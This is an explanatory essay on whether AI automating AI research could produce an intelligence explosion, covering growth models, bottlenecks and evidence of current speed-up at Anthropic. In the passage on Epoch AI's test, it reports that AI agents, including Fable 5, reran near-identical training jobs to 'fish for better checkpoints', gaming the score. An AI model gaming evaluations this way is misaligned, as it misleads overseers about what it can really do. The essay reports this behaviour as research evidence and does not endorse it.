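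*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a more basic objection to counting better AI as more researchers. The standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Only an increase in efficiency is like having more researchers.

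It is unclear whether the objection points to faster or slower progress. Extra copies of a mediocre system may be worth less than the standard model implies, but a more capable system may be worth more. Ord regards the efficiency model as a lower bound because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency. That seems right if they have enough computing power for both, but the model still doesn't describe how gains in intelligence would contribute to an intelligence explosion.

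### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if algorithm quality has grown faster than the research effort behind it, the returns to effort have outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress should then accelerate once better algorithms also multiply the research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used this kind of evidence to conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

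*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates of r. Its central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The central values suggest that the loop accelerates, but two of the three intervals extend below 1, so it could also fade.

Chan and colleagues used the central values to calculate how progress would accelerate under full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times faster. Software improvements currently double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, and if the first doubling takes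 that long, reaching the tenfold speedup takes about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any initial jump in the workforce, which would make the process faster. It also leaves out every bottleneck and assumes that r stays constant.

The average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much, whereas duplicated work should keep the figure below two. This may be because Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting paper authors, which can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work also drove progress.

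An estimate of r can suggest whether progress would accelerate, but forecasting when and how fast requires separate estimates of λ and β. The example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 has almost the same r as Chan and colleagues' average, but the difference between λ and β is only half as large. If the first doubling took 4.5 months in both cases, progress would take about 31 months to become ten times faster in the example, compared with 17 months for Chan and colleagues' average.

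Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could be higher or lower than estimated. The historical data come from a period when companies were also rapidly expanding their computing power, so the estimates of research progress may include gains that came from larger computers or that work only on them. This would make the estimated r too high. But most estimates cover only pretraining and leave out progress in later training and in the software around a model, which could make r too low. Economists have also tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the growth considered here.

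Counting computing power as a separate input makes the largest difference. Ho and Whitfill find that doing so could cut the effective returns to about a third, which would put them below 1. However, when Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, two versions of their model produced conflicting results.

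### Adding up the loops

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet do. Cunningham and colleagues developed a method that also covers partial automation. They draw each quantity as a point and each effect as an arrow between two points. An arrow from X to Y has an elasticity, e(X→Y), which is the percentage change in Y caused by a one percent change in X. The speed at which algorithms improve, dA/dt, is written Ȧ.

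The strength of one loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength is the sum over all loops that lead from A to Ȧ. If the total is above 1, a one percent rise in A speeds up improvement by more than one percent, so the growth rate rises even without growth in human staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In the Jones model, A affects Ȧ directly, with elasticity 1 − β. When AI supplies the labour, A also raises L with elasticity 1, and L raises Ȧ with elasticity λ. For λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the total elasticity is 0.5 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.2, the same exponent as before. If AI does only some of the work, so that a one percent rise in A adds just half a percent to effective labour, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and progress fades even though r is still 1.4.

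In their baseline model, Cunningham and colleagues keep human labour and add the capability of AI systems, C, as another source of better algorithms. With the amount of human labour held constant, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

e(A→Ȧ) + e(A→C)·e(C→Ȧ) > 1

The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on how hard the next ones are to find. The second is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Equivalently, the condition is that r times the percentage increase in research effort from a one percent rise in A exceeds 1. With r = 1.4, research effort must grow by more than about 0.71 percent for every one percent gain in efficiency.

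This method only requires measuring how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly better. That is an advantage because the full relationship between intelligence and research output is very poorly understood. Using current data, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is below the threshold but getting stronger. Their result holds only for when the data were measured, because the elasticities change as AI takes over more tasks or as some other input runs short.

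### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The C in the core loop needs to include only the abilities that help AI improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide capability into a narrow part, C₁, which feeds back into research, and a broad part, C₂, which matters to the rest of the economy. C₂ has no effect on whether the loop accelerates, so AI could keep getting better at making training cheaper while making only ordinary progress at running a business or treating patients.

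For broad capability to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep carrying over to it. If S is the total loop strength and q is the percentage change in e(A→C₂) when A rises by one percent, the condition is S + q > 1. Suppose that S = 1.2 and q = −0.3, so that S + q = 0.9. After ten doublings of A, algorithmic efficiency is growing four times as fast as at the start, but each percentage point of growth adds only an eighth as much to broad capability. Broad capability is therefore growing half as fast as at the start.

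Something like this could happen if broad abilities depend on data that AI researchers can't easily produce. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it mainly in work that a program can check, such as software and mathematics. They also note that the boundary is not firm, because a narrow system optimized only for benchmark scores might find a much better way of learning that would help with everything else.

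Acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose that training has two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If a process has two parts that each use half the resources at first, making the second part ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 percent of the original. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total to 50 percent. Progress on the second part may keep accelerating, but once that part uses almost no resources, further progress on it barely reduces the total. The same limit applied on a small scale when AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel that took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time.

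Rapid growth can also end because an algorithm is close to perfect. If a kernel uses 50 percent of what the hardware can do, nobody can more than double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model architectures, which are expensive to test. They cite an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at roughly $2,500 for each one percent gain in speed. A loop that relied on such agents would start quickly and then stall, unless better agents could find the harder improvements.

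### When money and hardware join in

So far we have assumed that computing power is constant. But better AI also attracts money, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. Several stocks then grow at once and affect one another, so adding up the loops that run through A alone is no longer enough to tell whether self-improvement will speed up or fade.

Consider just two stocks, algorithmic efficiency A and computing power T, with invented numbers. A one percent rise in A speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.8 percent and the accumulation of chips by 0.4 percent. A one percent rise in T speeds up the improvement of algorithms by 0.3 percent and the accumulation of chips by 0.6 percent. These four numbers form a matrix:

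| | Effect of 1% more A | Effect of 1% more T |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which A improves | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Speed at which T accumulates | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Neither stock could sustain acceleration alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1. But if A rises by 1 percent and T by 0.87 percent, the improvement of algorithms speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.87 = 1.06 percent, and the accumulation of chips by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.92 percent. Each speed rises by 1.06 times the percentage increase in its stock. That factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, the amount by which it multiplies the mix of changes that comes to prevail over time. The system accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1. With two stocks, this happens when the product of the cross-effects, here 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, is larger than the product of the amounts by which the two separate loops fall short of 1, here 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

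Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to five stocks: algorithms (A), training computing power (T), data (D), computing power for experiments (E) and computing power for running AI researchers (K). Let Y be economic output, and let s stand for e(A→Ȧ). If spending on computing power and data rises in proportion to output, and if neither s nor the second term below reaches 1 by itself, the condition becomes a sum of three terms:

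e(A→C)·e(C→Ȧ)/(1−s)

+ e(C→Y)·[e(T→C) + e(D→C)]

+ e(A→C)·e(C→Y)·[e(E→Ȧ) + e(K→Ȧ)]/(1−s) > 1

The first term is the core loop. The second is the loop in which better AI funds more training and data, which can run without any improvement in algorithms. The third is the loop in which better AI funds the computing power that researchers use. If the core loop contributed only 0.7, economic loops worth 0.2 each would bring the total to 1.1. Y can be the output of a whole economy or the revenue of a single company. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is already operating, though they don't estimate its strength.

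*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive, as better chips do for AI software. Under the paper's eigenvalue condition, growth becomes explosive if the links between sectors, combined with the money that comes from higher output, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automated software research but automated only 5 percent of research in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate did not change the result as long as automation advanced quickly enough. The simulation shows how much a little automation elsewhere can add to a strong software loop, but the six-year timeline depends on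 trends continuing far beyond anything seen so far.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgments. By these estimates, the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. A software explosion could fade within a year or two, and a longer acceleration driven by hardware could still come later.

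### Why the length of each generation matters

In all these models, each improvement, however small, immediately starts to help with the next one. Ord's work examines what happens without that assumption, and without the assumption that progress depends on a simple power of A.

We start with the second assumption. If dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive, the time A takes to grow from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from A₀ to infinity. Growth is singular only if this integral is finite. The integral is finite when f(A) is any power of A above 1, but it is infinite when f(A) = A·log A, even though the growth rate still rises without limit. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it is always finite. Ord suggests that such a loop could arise if each AI researcher's output increased with the logarithm of the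 total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would prevent this, so in continuous time this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions.

The range becomes much wider once each trip round the loop takes time. Let Aₙ be the level of technology after n trips. Then:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, A reaches infinity after one unit of time in the continuous equation. If each generation instead takes one unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.26 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite after any finite number of generations. Singular growth is therefore impossible if generation time is fixed, or if it shrinks but never falls below some minimum, however large the gain from each generation.

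Singular growth thus requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

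The theorem classifies loops by what happens in the limit, which can be a poor guide to what people would experience. Ord compares two loops, of which the one that never becomes singular would be far more alarming to live through. In that loop, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Its generation times add up to infinity, so it is never singular, but if A starts at 1, it has more than 600 digits after just over two years. In the other loop, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. This loop is singular, but it takes about a century to reach infinity, and after fifty years it has added only about 69 to A.

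Whether AI progress is faster than exponential also depends partly on the scale used for A. Chess ratings, for example, are a logarithm of playing strength, so steady linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Changing the scale usually doesn't affect whether progress is singular, because if a number goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some scales can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a system's average time between failures on a set of tasks becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 percent. Ord warns that METR's time horizon, a popular measure of how long a task AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn.

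### What this changes in practice

Ord's results are a reason not to treat the dates when these models reach infinity as forecasts. In the earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and a first doubling of one year, efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. But if a new generation takes at least three months, the continuous equation is no longer a reasonable approximation once the doubling time has fallen to three months. This happens after ten doublings, or 5.8 years, when efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

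Chan and colleagues' calculation reaches this limit sooner. By the time progress is ten times faster, algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every two weeks, so it would double more than six times during a single three-month training run. Their figure of 1.5 years therefore holds only if developers drastically shorten those runs or use most improvements without them. Both are possible, but the equations simply assume that one of them happens.

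Ord finds it more plausible that growth would pass through several phases. It starts at the exponential rate that people can sustain, then speeds up as AI takes over the work and generations get shorter. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential rate, and it eventually levels off as the technology nears some limit. Only the second phase is faster than exponential, and none of the phases reaches a singularity.

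Ruling out a singularity, in which progress would become infinitely fast, changes the safety concerns very little. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The danger of having too little time to notice problems and respond depends on how fast progress becomes.

If an AI company's technology improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, many standard models would imply that it was heading for a singularity. Ord shows that this pattern can continue forever without one. A loop strength above 1 today is evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the outcome also depends on returns at levels of ability that nobody has reached. Present estimates are also too noisy to show which side of 1 the loop strength is on when it is close to 1. Companies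 can, however, directly observe how long each generation takes and how much further that time can shrink. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report this, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

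## What could hold the speed-up back?

The equations in the previous section mostly treat research as a matter of labour, which AI could supply in huge amounts. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs, and parts of it may still need people. A shortage of any of these could slow the loop without stopping its acceleration. If every generation took twice as long, an accelerating loop would still accelerate, but it would take twice as long to reach the same point. A shortage would stop the acceleration only if it made each further improvement in AI add so little to research that the loop strength fell below the threshold.

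### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to test it. Millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might have ideas far faster than they could test them. But they could also think harder about which experiments to run, and design each one to reveal more.

Economists would ask whether labour and computing power are substitutes, so that plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, or complements, so that it doesn't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Suppose that both inputs count equally, and that a company adds more and more AI researchers without adding any computing power for experiments. Its research effort then grows as follows:

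| Research labour | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

With σ = 0.5, research effort can never more than double. If computing power counted for a tenth at the start instead of half, research effort could grow at most tenfold. Progress would continue at that limit, but the company would be like one with a fixed research staff, and new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

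Whitfill and Wu worked out how σ affects whether self-improvement accelerates. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs count equally, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, the loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this last condition fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

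The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily use chips in place of staff will buy far more computing power per employee when the price falls. The estimate was 2.58, so halving the relative price of computing power raises the amount per employee sixfold. This suggests that computing power and staff are strong substitutes.

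The answer reversed when they counted experiments instead of raw computing power. They assumed that an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the training runs of the biggest models. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The estimated σ was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers doesn't help without also adding experiments.

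Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also took a reported figure for OpenAI in 2024, a third as much computing power for research as for training, and applied it to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 percent of R&D computing power and final training runs took 10 percent. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power in another way.

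The speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips. If experiments have to be near full size, a more efficient algorithm doesn't allow more of them, because it makes the largest training run more powerful in the same proportion.

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, although other small experiments may reveal little about what works at full size. If runs a thousandth of full size were informative enough, a company could do a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size run. This would make research much faster, but a constant advantage doesn't affect whether research accelerates. To affect that, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning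 from small runs. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation is plausible, but say that settling the question will take more data.

In the worst case, this limit would stop a software-only loop from accelerating, but progress would continue because companies keep buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI research would then advance roughly as fast as people, or AI, could build more hardware.

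### Data

The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them at the task.

In mathematics and programming, developers have got around much of the data shortage by training models on the models' own attempts at problems, because a program can check the answers. The method also partly suits AI research. In biology, checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore lead to the narrow acceleration described in the previous section.

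Better algorithms can also learn more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. If that is right, the supply of data matters less than it seems to.

In 2024, researchers showed that when each generation of models trains only on text from the one before, quality degrades over the generations, an effect known as model collapse. Rare information is especially easy to lose. If a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model writes a thousand documents for its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor has no way to learn it.

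Later work found that training on real data alongside generated data prevents the collapse, because the original text still contains whatever the models leave out. Companies have no reason to throw that text away, so model collapse is more a mistake to avoid than a limit on the loop. Keeping the old text doesn't produce new text, though, and the shortage remains in fields where nobody can easily check a model's answers.

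### Work that AI can't yet do

Research as a whole, like a training process that AI can only partly improve, is limited by the part that AI does not speed up. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, research as a whole becomes 4.8 times faster, and no further improvement in the automated part could make it more than five times faster. With 95 percent automated, the same hundredfold improvement makes research 17 times faster. If the share of work done by people never shrank, the acceleration would therefore stop.

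The best evidence about which parts resist automation comes from a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

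The agents did all the engineering without help. They debugged their computing setup, ran hundreds of experiments and began with hypotheses similar to the researchers' early ideas. But they gave up on those ideas too easily. One agent had to design a method for detecting when a model is given data unlike the data it was built for. It tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. At that point it still had about 110 hours left, and it finished with more than half its budget unspent.

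AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could be used to train better research agents, provided the reviewers can tell good work from bad. The experiment couldn't show whether they can, because both papers deserved rejection.

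Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether the problem was specific to one model, the team repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the same failures appeared. This agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI R&D.

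*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a different test, which Epoch AI ran on some newer models. The models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The paper's technique was a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. Sol achieved at most 15 percent of the original technique's gains, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anthropic's restrictions may have affected Fable 5 here too.

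The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, so they had much less to invent, but they still fell short of its results. This qualifies Kirgis and colleagues' finding that agents can already handle the engineering, since running experiments without help is evidently easier than getting a new method to work as well as its inventors did. The newest models aren't reliable substitutes for staff either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. All these results could soon be out of date, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR find that models' abilities in AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

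Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, accepts these failures but denies that they matter much. Patel notes that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, without showing much ability to ask deep questions of its own. AI companies mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model. That question is well defined and has a measurable answer, so persistence and wide knowledge may be enough to answer it.

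In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree that progress on narrow, checkable goals such as efficiency could be fast, but they don't expect it to lead to explosive progress. Narayanan predicts elsewhere that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the essential work between tasks that is hard to write down. If so, people will remain a bottleneck, which Narayanan welcomes because it helps them stay in control. Nobody yet knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge.

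### Training time

Even with unlimited chips and perfect AI researchers, training a large model from scratch takes time. If each generation takes three months of research and three months of training, instantaneous research would only halve the total time.

A company can avoid a long pretraining run by improving a model it already has. The later stages of training are shorter, and AI is starting to shorten them further. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. It's unclear how far a company could get this way. If later training mostly brings out abilities that a model learned in pretraining, as some researchers suspect, the gains will run out and the company will have to pretrain a new model.

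More efficient algorithms can also shorten pretraining itself. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, a 90-day run could take nine days and produce a model of the same ability. But a company that uses the whole gain to finish sooner gets no better model, so it has to divide each gain between speed and ability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how tightly training time would constrain the loop.

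Ord's results imply that a minimum training time would rule out singular growth but wouldn't prevent each generation from bringing a larger improvement than the last. Of the limits here, this one most clearly slows the loop, but it is also the least likely to stop it.

### Can automation outrun the limits?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the limits currently far outweigh the feedback. Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

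Part of the argument rests on OpenAI's own figures, which Naam (2026) summarises in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* The company's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7 percent more experiments for every doubling of tokens. Anthropic reports that it has relied heavily on stronger AI systems to keep up its present rate of progress, which suggests that some of the extra help offsets the growing difficulty of research. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes similar findings by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more.

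The figure for experiments is striking but hard to interpret. Agents also write code and analyse results, and the count wouldn't rise if they helped researchers choose better experiments. If OpenAI's chips were already busy, the figure may reflect the shortage of computing power more than the value of the agents.

Naam also doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would make up for the weakness of the loop. Parallel agents can solve many problems faster, but on harder problems the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly and may disappear. A calculation by Ord, reported in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), is less discouraging. In it, using ten times as many agents has the effect of giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7 in the growth equations, which means a substantial loss to duplicated work, but not enough to rule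 out an intelligence explosion.

Naam's estimate of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is much closer to the threshold. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point rise in the index makes AI R&D at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. If the threshold is 1, their estimate of the loop's strength is about 0.6, and Naam's is between 0.1 and 0.2. The gap between them shows how uncertain the inputs are, though both are below the threshold.

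In Davidson and colleagues' network model, described in the previous section, fast enough automation overcame the limits set by hard-to-automate tasks. Amdahl's law helps explain how. When people do 20 percent of the work, research can go at most five times faster, but the limit rises to ten times when they do 10 percent and twenty times when they do 5 percent. If AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, the limit can rise before research reaches it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this effect by assuming that each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by a fixed percentage.

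This is consistent with Naam, who measures the loop as it is now. Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if automation spread quickly through both hardware and software research, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues find that the contribution of better AI to research has been rising lately. At 9 percent, it would have to rise by only two thirds to reach the threshold of 15 percent. On Naam's figures it would have to rise at least fivefold, which leaves much more time for one of the limits to take effect.

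## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

How soon the loop could reach the threshold depends on how much AI contributes to research now and how fast that contribution is growing. At Anthropic in 2026, engineers added eight times as much code as before, staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, and the company's models improved about twice as fast as in earlier years. These figures differ but could all be accurate, because coding is only part of a researcher's job, and researchers' work is only one of the things that improve models.

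### Code, surveys and experiments

The figure for code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which compares the second quarter of 2026 with the years before coding agents. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. An agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job, or write software that nobody would have bothered to write before. Automatic tests catch only some of the bad code. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests.

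Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. Suppose, for illustration, that code and all other work count equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives 2.8 times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave a factor above 2, but they all assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is in doubt. If the same job now takes twice as many lines, the factor in the illustration falls to 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

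Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same kind of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Abilities are clearly growing quickly, but a 52-fold speedup in one kind of task doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same factor. In the OpenAI figures in the previous section, token use similarly rose far more than the number of experiments.

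Surveys of researchers should capture AI's effect on all of their work. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the measure. METR expected such a gap because someone who can finish a three-hour task in one hour will also take on tasks that were never worth three hours, and those add less value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027.

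All such answers require people to imagine how their year would have gone without AI. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Speed-up figures are also easy to misread. In April, Anthropic published a fourfold speed-up figure for its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, on a strict interpretation, Anthropic would have to value its AI systems exactly as much as having no AI but every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought such a large speed-up was very unlikely at the time.

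Experiments avoid the guesswork by having people do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower. METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and more developers, but it became unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably gained least from it, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

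### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead starts from the models that the research produces. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, most of which it used to analyse the data.

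The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes models that the company hasn't released. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the faster rate as about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

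The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for doubts about METR's method. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations that METR considered for this difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to score.

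METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

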